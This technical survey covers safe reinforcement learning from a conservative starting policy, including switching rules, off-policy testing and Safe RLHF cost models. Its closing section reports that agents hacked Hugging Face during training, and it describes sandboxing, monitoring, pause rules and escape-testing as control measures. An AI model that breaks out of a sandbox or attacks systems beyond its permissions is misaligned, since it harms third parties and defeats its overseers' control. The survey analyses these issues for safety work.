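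S-3PO requires that the robot start in a safe state, that its dynamics have no randomness, and that the model match reality exactly. Its proof that a safe correction always exists assumes that only one obstacle is dangerous at a time, so it doesn't cover driving between two rows of boxes. S-3PO removes the need for a safe first policy by assuming a perfect model, so it doesn't help the robot whose floor has less grip than the simulated floor.

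### SOOPER's switching rule

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with an imperfect model and a conservative policy. A new policy controls the robot for as long as the conservative one, kept as a backup, could still finish the episode within the safety budget.

Like ActSafe and SBSRL, SOOPER assumes that this first policy is safe under all plausible dynamics. A policy from SPiDR, or one trained pessimistically on logged data, is meant to satisfy that assumption. The formal version also requires that, from every state, the backup's expected future cost be no higher than that of the best feasible policy. A backup that has only driven along wide corridors may not meet this requirement in a narrow gap between boxes.

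At each step, the new policy proposes an action. The program lets the robot take it only if

cost so far + γᵗ × Q(state, action) < budget

where t is the step number and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and the backup controls it from then on. Finding the worst plausible model would be too expensive. Instead, the program simulates the backup in its best single model and adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty at each step, which the paper proves is at least as cautious.

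In one rollout for the wheeled robot, the budget is 25 contacts, the episode lasts 1,000 steps and there is no discounting. The backup averages 14 contacts per episode when it drives alone.

| Step | Contacts so far | Predicted contacts to come | Allowance for uncertainty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 18 | New policy |
| 300 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 20 | New policy |
| 600 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 22 | New policy |
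| 700 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 26 | Backup |

At step 700, the new policy selects a turn into a narrow gap that the robot has rarely visited. The predicted contacts and the allowance both rise, and the total exceeds 25, so the backup takes over before the robot enters the gap. The backup makes four more contacts on its usual route, and the episode ends with 21. The new policy made many more contacts than the backup would have, but it left enough for the backup to finish the episode within 25.

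The switch never comes too late, because each test already includes the expected cost of letting the backup take over at the next step. If the total was below 25 at step 699, the backup could take over at step 700 and still keep the episode's cost within 25 on average. The proof requires the backup to stay in control until the episode ends.

Because the limit is on expected cost, a single run can still exceed it. If the total is already 24.5, a few unlucky contacts are enough to push it over the limit, even with the backup in control.

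A backup with little slack delays learning, as in OptPess-LP. If the backup averages 22 contacts and the allowance is 4, the total is already 26 before the robot moves, so the backup controls the whole episode.

### Planning around the switch

SOOPER trains its new policy inside the learned model, where violations do no harm. An episode in this model ends whenever the rule would switch to the backup, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would have earned from there. If that estimate is 30, the learner comes to prefer a route that avoids the switch and earns 50. If the only such route earns 20, the learner does better to let the backup take over.

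The cost budget affects the learner only through the early endings, so the learner needs no multiplier or separate constraint. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The robot then collects data there, subject to the switching rule. This data shrinks the allowance, which lets the new policy go further in later episodes. When the experimenters removed the early endings from the model in two tasks, the learner got no signal that it was triggering the backup, and its costs remained high.

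The paper proves two theorems. One states that, with high probability, every episode meets the budget. The other limits the total regret over N episodes to a constant times

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. This covers the reward lost during learning, while the earlier analysis of ActSafe covers only the final policy. The paper calls the bound sublinear, meaning that the average loss per episode shrinks to zero, but this is true only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. Doubling Γ multiplies the bound by about 11, so it says more about smooth, simple dynamics than about complicated ones.

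Both theorems also assume normally distributed noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics and costs can change, and a model whose error bars contain the true values. The program uses an ensemble of neural networks as the model and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. This may work well, but the theorems don't prove that the model's error bars are correct.

### SOOPER's experiments

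All the algorithms in the experiments started from the same policy, which makes the comparison fairer than most in this field. The other algorithms were SAILR, which also uses a backup, and two common methods that don't guarantee safety during learning, CRPO and a primal-dual method.

In five simulated tasks, SPiDR trained the first policy under one set of dynamics, and learning continued under another. The tasks included a walking humanoid and the race car with the missing tyre forces. SOOPER kept the average cost within budget throughout learning in all five, with five random seeds per task. Where other methods also stayed within budget, SOOPER's reward was similar or higher. In the navigation task that started from 2 million logged steps, SOOPER stayed within budget and outperformed all the other methods.

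The real race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and the program chose an action 60 times per second. The first policy came from a simulator. Over five seeds, SOOPER stayed within the safety constraint throughout learning and finished with roughly twice the first policy's reward. SOOPER also worked when it started from the policy trained on logged data.

This is strong evidence that a poor but conservative policy can be enough to start from, but none of the results shows how SOOPER behaves when its central assumption fails because that policy isn't conservative enough. In one test, SOOPER stayed within budget despite random disturbances of up to a quarter of the largest possible action, which were absent when the first policies were trained. The paper attributes this to the first policies still being conservative enough. Further tests used three first policies with different degrees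 of caution, but all three were safe.

### SAILR

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduced SAILR five years earlier. SAILR limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, such as a two-legged robot falling over. It compares the estimated probability of reaching such a state after each proposed action with the probability if the backup chose the action instead. If the proposed action is riskier by more than a threshold, the backup takes over.

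This rule depends only on the added risk of one action, whereas SOOPER keeps a running total. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the new policy adds a risk of 0.5% at each of 100 steps. The rule never intervenes, although the robot has roughly a 40% chance of failing by the end of the episode. SAILR discourages such policies during training instead of adding up the risk in each episode.

In SAILR, as in SOOPER, an intervention ends the episode in the training data, but SAILR gives the learner a fixed reward of −1 however well the backup would have done from there. Wagener and colleagues require only that the backup is safe from the initial state with high probability. They prove that the final policy is at most slightly more dangerous than the backup, even when it runs without the backup. SOOPER's theorem covers only the new policy and the backup together, so its robot must keep using the backup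 and the switching rule.

SAILR's guarantee on reward is weaker. If P is the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, the final policy may lose up to

2P/(1 − γ)

plus a small training error. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100. The bound is 20 if P is 0.1, and it becomes uninformative once P reaches 0.5. Wagener and colleagues suggest using new data to improve the intervention rule, which would lower P. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* objects that they give no conditions under which P must vanish. SOOPER's analysis provides them, at the price of its stronger assumptions about the dynamics.

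### Testing the policy on the machine

All these backup methods rely on a claim that the first policy is safe, and somebody has to check that claim. As *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) points out, calling a policy safe describes what the data support, not the policy itself. The same policy may count as unproven today and safe next month, after more runs.

Take the shorter version of the robot's task, in which an episode has 100 steps and therefore a cost between 0 and 100. The engineers want to show with 95% confidence that the true average is below 25, and they measure an average of 20. Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only independent runs and a known range, gives the number of episodes:

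n = range² × ln(1/0.05) / (2 × margin²) = 100² × 3.0 / (2 × 5²) ≈ 600

For the full task, with 1,000 steps and a possible cost of 1,000, the same margin requires 60,000 episodes.

If the cost varies much less than its range allows, other methods need fewer episodes. For example, if its standard deviation is 10, an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured spread, needs about 260 episodes of the shorter task. A t-test needs only 13 because it assumes the average is roughly normally distributed.

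The t-test fails when a policy is usually safe and occasionally disastrous. A policy that makes 18 contacts in 90% of episodes and 100 contacts in the rest averages about 26, which is over budget. But 13 episodes have a 25% chance of including no disaster, and the policy then passes easily. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* therefore calls methods that rely on the t-test or the bootstrap, which resamples the measured results, only "semi-safe".

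The calculation is different if the constraint limits how often violations happen. A policy that violates the constraint in 1 run out of 1,000 has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of completing n runs cleanly. This probability falls below 5% at about 3,000 runs, so engineers need about that many clean runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000. If a single violation occurs, they need about 4,700 runs in total to reach the same conclusion. Real experiments use far fewer runs. Even if all five of a policy's trials on the race car had been clean, they would have ruled out only violation rates above 45%, and ten clean trials on the Go1 would have ruled out only rates above 26%.

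The larger difficulty is that these runs use a policy nobody has yet shown to be safe. If the robot's true average in the shorter task is 30 contacts per episode, 600 test episodes produce about 3,000 more contacts than the budget allows. The engineers can stop when the results look bad, but by then some of the harm has happened. This kind of test is acceptable when the contacts are bumps into plastic cones, but for crashes it has the same problem as learning by trial and error.

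*Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the number of runs by collecting the data with a different policy. It derives this policy from logged data so that the estimate varies no more than it would if the candidate collected the data, and the policy's expected cost exceeds the candidate's by at most a chosen percentage. With an allowance of 10%, if the candidate averages 20 contacts, the new policy averages at most 22. But if the candidate averages 30, the new policy may average 33, because the limit depends on the candidate's cost, not on the budget.

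### Testing the policy on logged data

The alternative is to estimate the candidate's cost without running it, using episodes another policy has already produced. Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh developed methods for this in 2015. According to *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018), these methods reweight the logged episodes by importance sampling, as FDPI does, and then compute a high-confidence bound. The 2015 work computed a lower bound on reward, whereas checking a cost requires an upper bound.

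The weights are the main weakness of this method. Suppose the robot passes ten junctions in each episode, the logged controller turned left or right at random, and the candidate always turns left. On average, only one logged episode in 1,024 matches the candidate at every junction. That episode gets a weight of 1,024, because the candidate is 1,024 times as likely as the logged controller to produce it, and the others get a weight of zero.

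With 500 logged episodes, there is a 61% chance that none of them matches. The estimated cost is then zero, so the candidate looks safe. Zero is the lowest possible cost, so this is the most dangerous way for the estimate to be wrong, whereas an estimate of zero for a reward would be cautious. A t-test or a bootstrap wouldn't catch the mistake, because 500 zeros have no spread. An empirical Bernstein bound would, because it allows for the largest value a weighted cost can take, which is 102,400 here. But with that bound, approving a candidate that averages 20 contacts would take about 430,000 logged episodes, compared with 260 if the robot ran the candidate itself.

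*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses such a bound for tasks in which each episode is a single decision, and notes that the estimate still varies widely when the logged policy rarely chose the action being evaluated. Single decisions are easier to evaluate than long episodes because they involve only one weight. In long episodes, only policies that behave much like the old one can pass a check based on importance sampling. The log also contains no evidence about actions the old controller never chose, which is a common problem because many hand-built controllers always choose the same action in a given state.

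A model can replace some of the missing data. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines a model's predictions with importance weights that correct its errors. In a simulated task of a car climbing a hill, the learner trained candidates on one part of the data and evaluated them on the rest. It picked the candidate with the highest lower bound on reward, or kept the old policy if no candidate's bound beat it. The combined estimate led to much larger improvements than importance sampling, mainly because the learner couldn't accept policies that differed greatly from the old one when it used importance sampling. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) instead finds all the functions for predicting future reward that are consistent with the log, up to statistical error, and reports the highest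 and lowest values among them.

Testing many candidates also raises the risk that an unsafe one passes by luck. If the engineers test 20 unsafe policies independently, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *SNPL* (2025) corrects for this. It first shortens the list of candidates, adding random noise so that the choice depends less on accidents in the data. It then computes bounds that hold for all the remaining candidates together. If none passes, it returns the existing policy. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit.

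Falling back on the existing policy is a sound rule for a company improving a system already in use, but it doesn't help engineers looking for their first safe policy, because they have no existing policy to fall back on.

### How much of the problem remains

These methods solve part of the problem. The agent can learn from safety violations in a simulator, so the first policy on the real machine only has to be cautious. On the race car, a starting policy with about half the final reward was good enough. Engineers may well be able to train a cautious first policy even if they could never have written a good controller.

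The remaining difficulty is in the simulator or the data. Engineers must know how wrong the simulator can be to be sure of SPiDR's policy, and that the learner's set of plausible dynamics includes the true dynamics to be sure of SOOPER's rule. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one and the engineers allow too little for error, the first policy is unsafe and the initial estimate of its future cost is probably too low, so the backup and the rule that triggers it can fail together.

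The methods can also leave engineers still without a safe first policy. A larger allowance leaves fewer policies that meet the budget, and if the simulator is poor enough, none do. As and colleagues advise engineers in this position to improve the simulator or use safe online learning, citing ActSafe. But ActSafe also needs a safe first policy, and improving the simulator usually requires data from the real machine.

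Relying on a simulator is still worthwhile, because its error is much easier to measure than a policy's safety. At each step on the real machine, engineers can compare the simulator's prediction with the outcome. At 60 steps per second, ten minutes of driving gives 36,000 comparisons, although neighbouring ones are not independent. The engineers can also start with slow movements in an empty room. In contrast, a test of the policy's average cost gives only one number per episode, and the episodes have to include the dangerous parts of the task.

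However, tests at low speed in an empty room are weak evidence of how safely the robot will drive fast between boxes. To extend the result, engineers must assume that the simulator's error changes gradually with speed and position, or let the robot go slightly faster and measure again. SafeOpt expands step by step from a safe seed in the same way, and both methods depend on how quickly the measured quantity can change. This works for a wheeled robot, which can begin at walking pace. A drone has no equally harmless first flight, so its engineers have to trust more of the simulator's predictions before they have tested them.

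## The starting policy when the agent is a language model

Unlike a drone, which has no harmless first flight, a language model can give a harmless first answer by refusing. Here the policy is the model itself, the state is the prompt plus any text written so far, and an action is a piece of the response. Before the first update, the model has already learned to predict text and usually to follow instructions, so it starts out competent, but it may still exceed its budget for harm.

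### A cost that another model estimates

Harm in text is harder to measure than the wheeled robot's contacts, which engineers could count, so developers train a second model to estimate it. The method extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

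Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to judge separately which response was more helpful and which was more harmful. They also had the workers label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model. The labels fix the zero point of the cost C, because the cost model learns to treat a response as harmful with probability 1/(1 + e^(−C)). A cost of 2 means an 88% probability of harm, and −2 means 12%.

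Dai and colleagues first required every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this constraint is hard to enforce with neural networks because it covers every possible response. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average cost instead. But harmless responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If nine responses cost −3 each and a tenth costs 20, the average is −0.7 and the policy satisfies the constraint. Müller and colleagues criticise the same kind of error cancellation, but here it happens between prompts.

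A language model's slack also depends on which prompts it receives. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses three sets of prompts with Alpaca-7B. On average, the model starts out unsafe on one set, nearly safe on another and safe on the third. Engineers can't tell whether a starting policy is feasible until they have chosen the prompts, and users will later send different ones.

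The cost model also makes mistakes. In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, it correctly classified 96%, 85% and 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe. A policy that the cost model scores as within budget can therefore be over budget by the judgment of the people who labelled the data. Training may make this worse, because a harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless can earn reward without a penalty.

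### Why refusing everything is a poor start

Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can be safe but unhelpful. Suppose the cost model gives every refusal a cost of −4 and the budget is 0. A model that refuses every prompt then has a slack of 4 and also satisfies the stricter constraint on each response. Engineers could write this policy in one line of code. It would violate a constraint only if the cost model rated some refusals as harmful, as it perhaps should when someone asks how to handle an overdose.

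The learner improves by comparing responses it has generated. If they are all refusals, it can learn which refusal people like best, but nothing about answering. A model that answers one prompt in 1,000 has nearly the same problem, because 88% of its batches of 128 responses contain no answers.

Refusals are also poor training data for the cost model. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers rank responses from the model being trained, and comparing two refusals doesn't help distinguish harmless responses from harmful ones. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmless and potentially harmful responses, and because its responses to the same prompt varied.

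A third difficulty comes from the way developers keep the model close to its starting point. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, Safe RLHF uses the KL divergence to stop the policy from moving far from a reference model, which is normally the starting policy. If β is the weight on this divergence and λ is the weight on cost, the best policy gives a response y a probability proportional to

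(reference model's probability of y) × exp((R(y) − λC(y)) / β)

where R(y) is the response's reward. Suppose a helpful answer and a refusal have the same cost, the answer earns 2 more in reward, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the answer by e⁴, or about 55. If the reference model gives the answer 1% of the time, the best policy gives it about 36% of the time. If the reference model gives it once in a million times, the best policy gives it about 55 times in a million. If the reference model never gives it, neither does the best policy.

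A better starting policy would refuse clearly harmful requests, leaving some slack in the safety constraint, and answer the rest so that the agent has something to learn from.

### Safe RLHF and its unsafe start

Alpaca-7B was not a safe starting policy. It is LLaMA-7B, a model trained to predict text, further trained on 52,000 examples of following instructions. On Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses harmful.

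Safe RLHF handles this with a Lagrange multiplier, which raises the weight on cost while the policy is over budget. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, uses the update

ln λ becomes ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − budget)

where α is a learning rate and the average cost is a moving average of the cost model's scores. The program also divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ. At λ = 9, cost therefore has 90% of the total weight and reward has 10%, which is close to Phase I.

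Because the update multiplies the excess by λ, λ grows slowly when it is small. With α = 0.1 and a constant excess of 2, λ takes about 46 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, but only 6 to rise from 0.5 to 1. Training can start from an infeasible policy, but how long the policy stays over budget depends partly on the arbitrary initial value of λ.

In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected responses and human judgments, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that provoked harmful responses (red-teaming). After the third round, the share of harmful responses had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations of helpfulness, the model's Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points, which on the usual scale means the final model would be preferred to Alpaca-7B in about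 89% of comparisons.

This is good evidence that training can recover from a very unsafe start without making the model useless. It is weaker evidence for the multiplier, because the later rounds also used new judgments and red-team prompts. In a separate comparison, Dai and colleagues tested the adjustable multiplier against seven fixed weights on cost. Weights of 5 or more reduced helpfulness too much, and weights of 0.5 or less reduced safety too much. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier.

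The violations during training did limited damage because the harmful responses went to scoring models and paid crowdworkers, not to the public. There was still some damage, since the crowdworkers had to read them. Dai and colleagues mention regular in-person meetings to support the workers' mental health.

Later methods mostly keep reward and cost separate but change how the model is trained. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* criticizes the memory and computation needed to train three models, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. That paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes each response.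 Because the starting policy never improves, the correction has to work for every response.

### A safety test at the end of training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which trains pessimistically and then tests the result. During training, the learner maximises reward subject to

measured average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ budget

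where K depends on the confidence required and the number of samples. One choice comes from the t-test. With 1,000 responses, a standard deviation of 5 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.26, so the measured average must be at least 0.26 below the budget.

The learner uses a wider margin than this during training, because it checks many policies against the same data. The final test uses data held out from training.

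The candidate policy may still fail the safety test. HC-RLHF then returns no solution, following the Seldonian framework of Philip Thomas and colleagues (2019). Developers have to collect more data, change the training or keep the model they already have.

Training can start from a model as harmful as Alpaca-7B because the guarantee covers only the model that passes the test. The safe fallback comes at the end of training, when developers can decline to release anything. This is as harmless as a robot standing still, and because training is over, the agent doesn't need to learn from it.

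Testing a language model also does less harm than testing a robot, because developers can generate and score thousands of responses in private, whereas testing a robot risks real physical contact. But the test measures the average score that the cost model gives on a particular distribution of prompts. A larger test won't reveal a kind of harm that the cost model misses, and a t-test can still miss rare disasters.

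### A barrier method for human feedback

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that policies may also need to be safe during training, not just at the end, because people may evaluate, inspect or deploy intermediate ones. They require every policy that generates data to be feasible, including the slightly altered copies their learner uses to estimate gradients. Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee covers only the main sequence of policies.

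The ZO-LBPG algorithm follows the gradient of the same log barrier as LB-SGD, with weight η and one term for each constraint. The new part is that it learns directly from yes-or-no human judgments, without observing rewards or costs or training models to predict them.

The learner estimates the slack from evaluators' judgments of whether each response meets the safety standard. Chen and colleagues assume a known formula that connects a response's true margin to the share of evaluators who approve it. Under the most common formula, 50% approval means a margin of 0 and 73% approval means a margin of about 1. The learner averages these margins over many responses and subtracts an allowance for error.

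To estimate the gradients, the method changes the weights slightly in a random direction and generates a second response to the same prompt. Evaluators say which response is more helpful and which is more harmless. If they find the second more helpful, moving the weights in that direction probably raises the reward. The method is called "zeroth-order" because it uses these comparisons in place of derivatives. Using the same random seed for both responses removes much of the noise, because the responses are identical until the two policies first choose different words. Each pair also has its own direction, whereas earlier methods used one direction for all the pairs in an update, which gives the right gradient on average but can be badly wrong for a single update.

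The learner then limits its step much as LB-SGD does, so that no update uses more than half of the measured slack.

All this requires a feasible starting policy, one that satisfies every constraint. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows a set of weights that satisfies every constraint with a positive margin. They suggest using a model trained on example responses that meets this condition, and they cite Safe RLHF. That paper is weak support for the assumption, because its model trained this way was Alpaca-7B, and 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses were harmful. Whether such a model is feasible depends on its training, the prompts and the thresholds, so it has to be checked.

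Under the theorem, if the starting policy is feasible and the policy and constraints meet several conditions, then with high probability every main policy keeps a slack of at least c × η and every altered copy keeps at least c × η / 2. The chance of failure is at most the number of updates times the chance of failure per update. The constant c falls quickly as constraints are added, from 1/12 for one constraint to about 1/100,000 for three, even in the most favourable case.

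The required number of human judgments grows as

1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷

where ε is the accuracy and d is the number of trainable parameters. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading term, 1/ε⁸, doesn't depend on d. But it is the larger term only when ε is below 1/d⁵. With eight parameters that means an accuracy finer than 1 in 32,768, so in practice the number of parameters matters a great deal. With a million parameters, d⁵ is 10³⁰.

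ZO-LBPG has been tested on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but the experiment trained only eight added parameters. It used Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models to simulate the evaluators, and compared ZO-LBPG with a primal-dual method that also learns from human judgments. Both methods started with a helpfulness score of 2.39.

| | ZO-LBPG | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|
| Final helpfulness | 2.74 | 2.94 |
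| Main policies over budget | None | 43.5% |
| Lowest estimated slack | 0.025 | −0.51 |

ZO-LBPG achieved about two thirds of the primal-dual method's improvement, with no measured violations in three runs. On a synthetic task with six states, it again had no violations, while about two thirds of the primal-dual method's policies were over budget.

These results show that the barrier can work on a language model's output, but not that anyone could train a whole model this way. With 256 evaluators per question, 300 updates required about 157 million simulated judgments. At 30 seconds per judgment, one person working without a break would need about 150 years. The theorem also doesn't cover the earlier training that taught Qwen to follow instructions and produced the safe starting policy.

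### Safety cases for agents with tools

When a language model can run code or use a network, its actions can do harm before anyone reviews them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The following month, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs.

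OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power.

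The proposed argument relies on alignment training, containment and monitoring, not on a proof that the starting policy is feasible. OpenAI doesn't use safe reinforcement learning terms such as "cost budget" or "feasible policy". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers should avoid rewarding models that exploit flaws in their tasks, strengthen the sandboxes (isolated environments) where agents run, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

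The review process also lets people stop a run. According to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, another team member must write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the safety case. Senior leaders then review it, and each can veto the run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It says OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain then. Frontier models train without live internet access, and OpenAI looks for gaps by having its strongest models try to escape.

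OpenAI restricts the agent's environment because it can't be sure the policy is safe. Safe exploration with a barrier method starts from a policy known to be safe, so the agent can act in the real environment. If containment holds, an unsafe starting policy does little harm outside the sandbox, much as the untrained robot does none in a simulator. But a capable agent might search for a way out, which the robot doesn't do. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone isn't enough.

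Training also changes what the sandbox has to contain. LB-SGD limits each update so that the next policy is also safe, but a successful test of today's model doesn't limit what the model can do after more training. Evidence collected before a run may therefore be out of date by the time the run ends. Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI's guidelines allow for this by requiring a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case.
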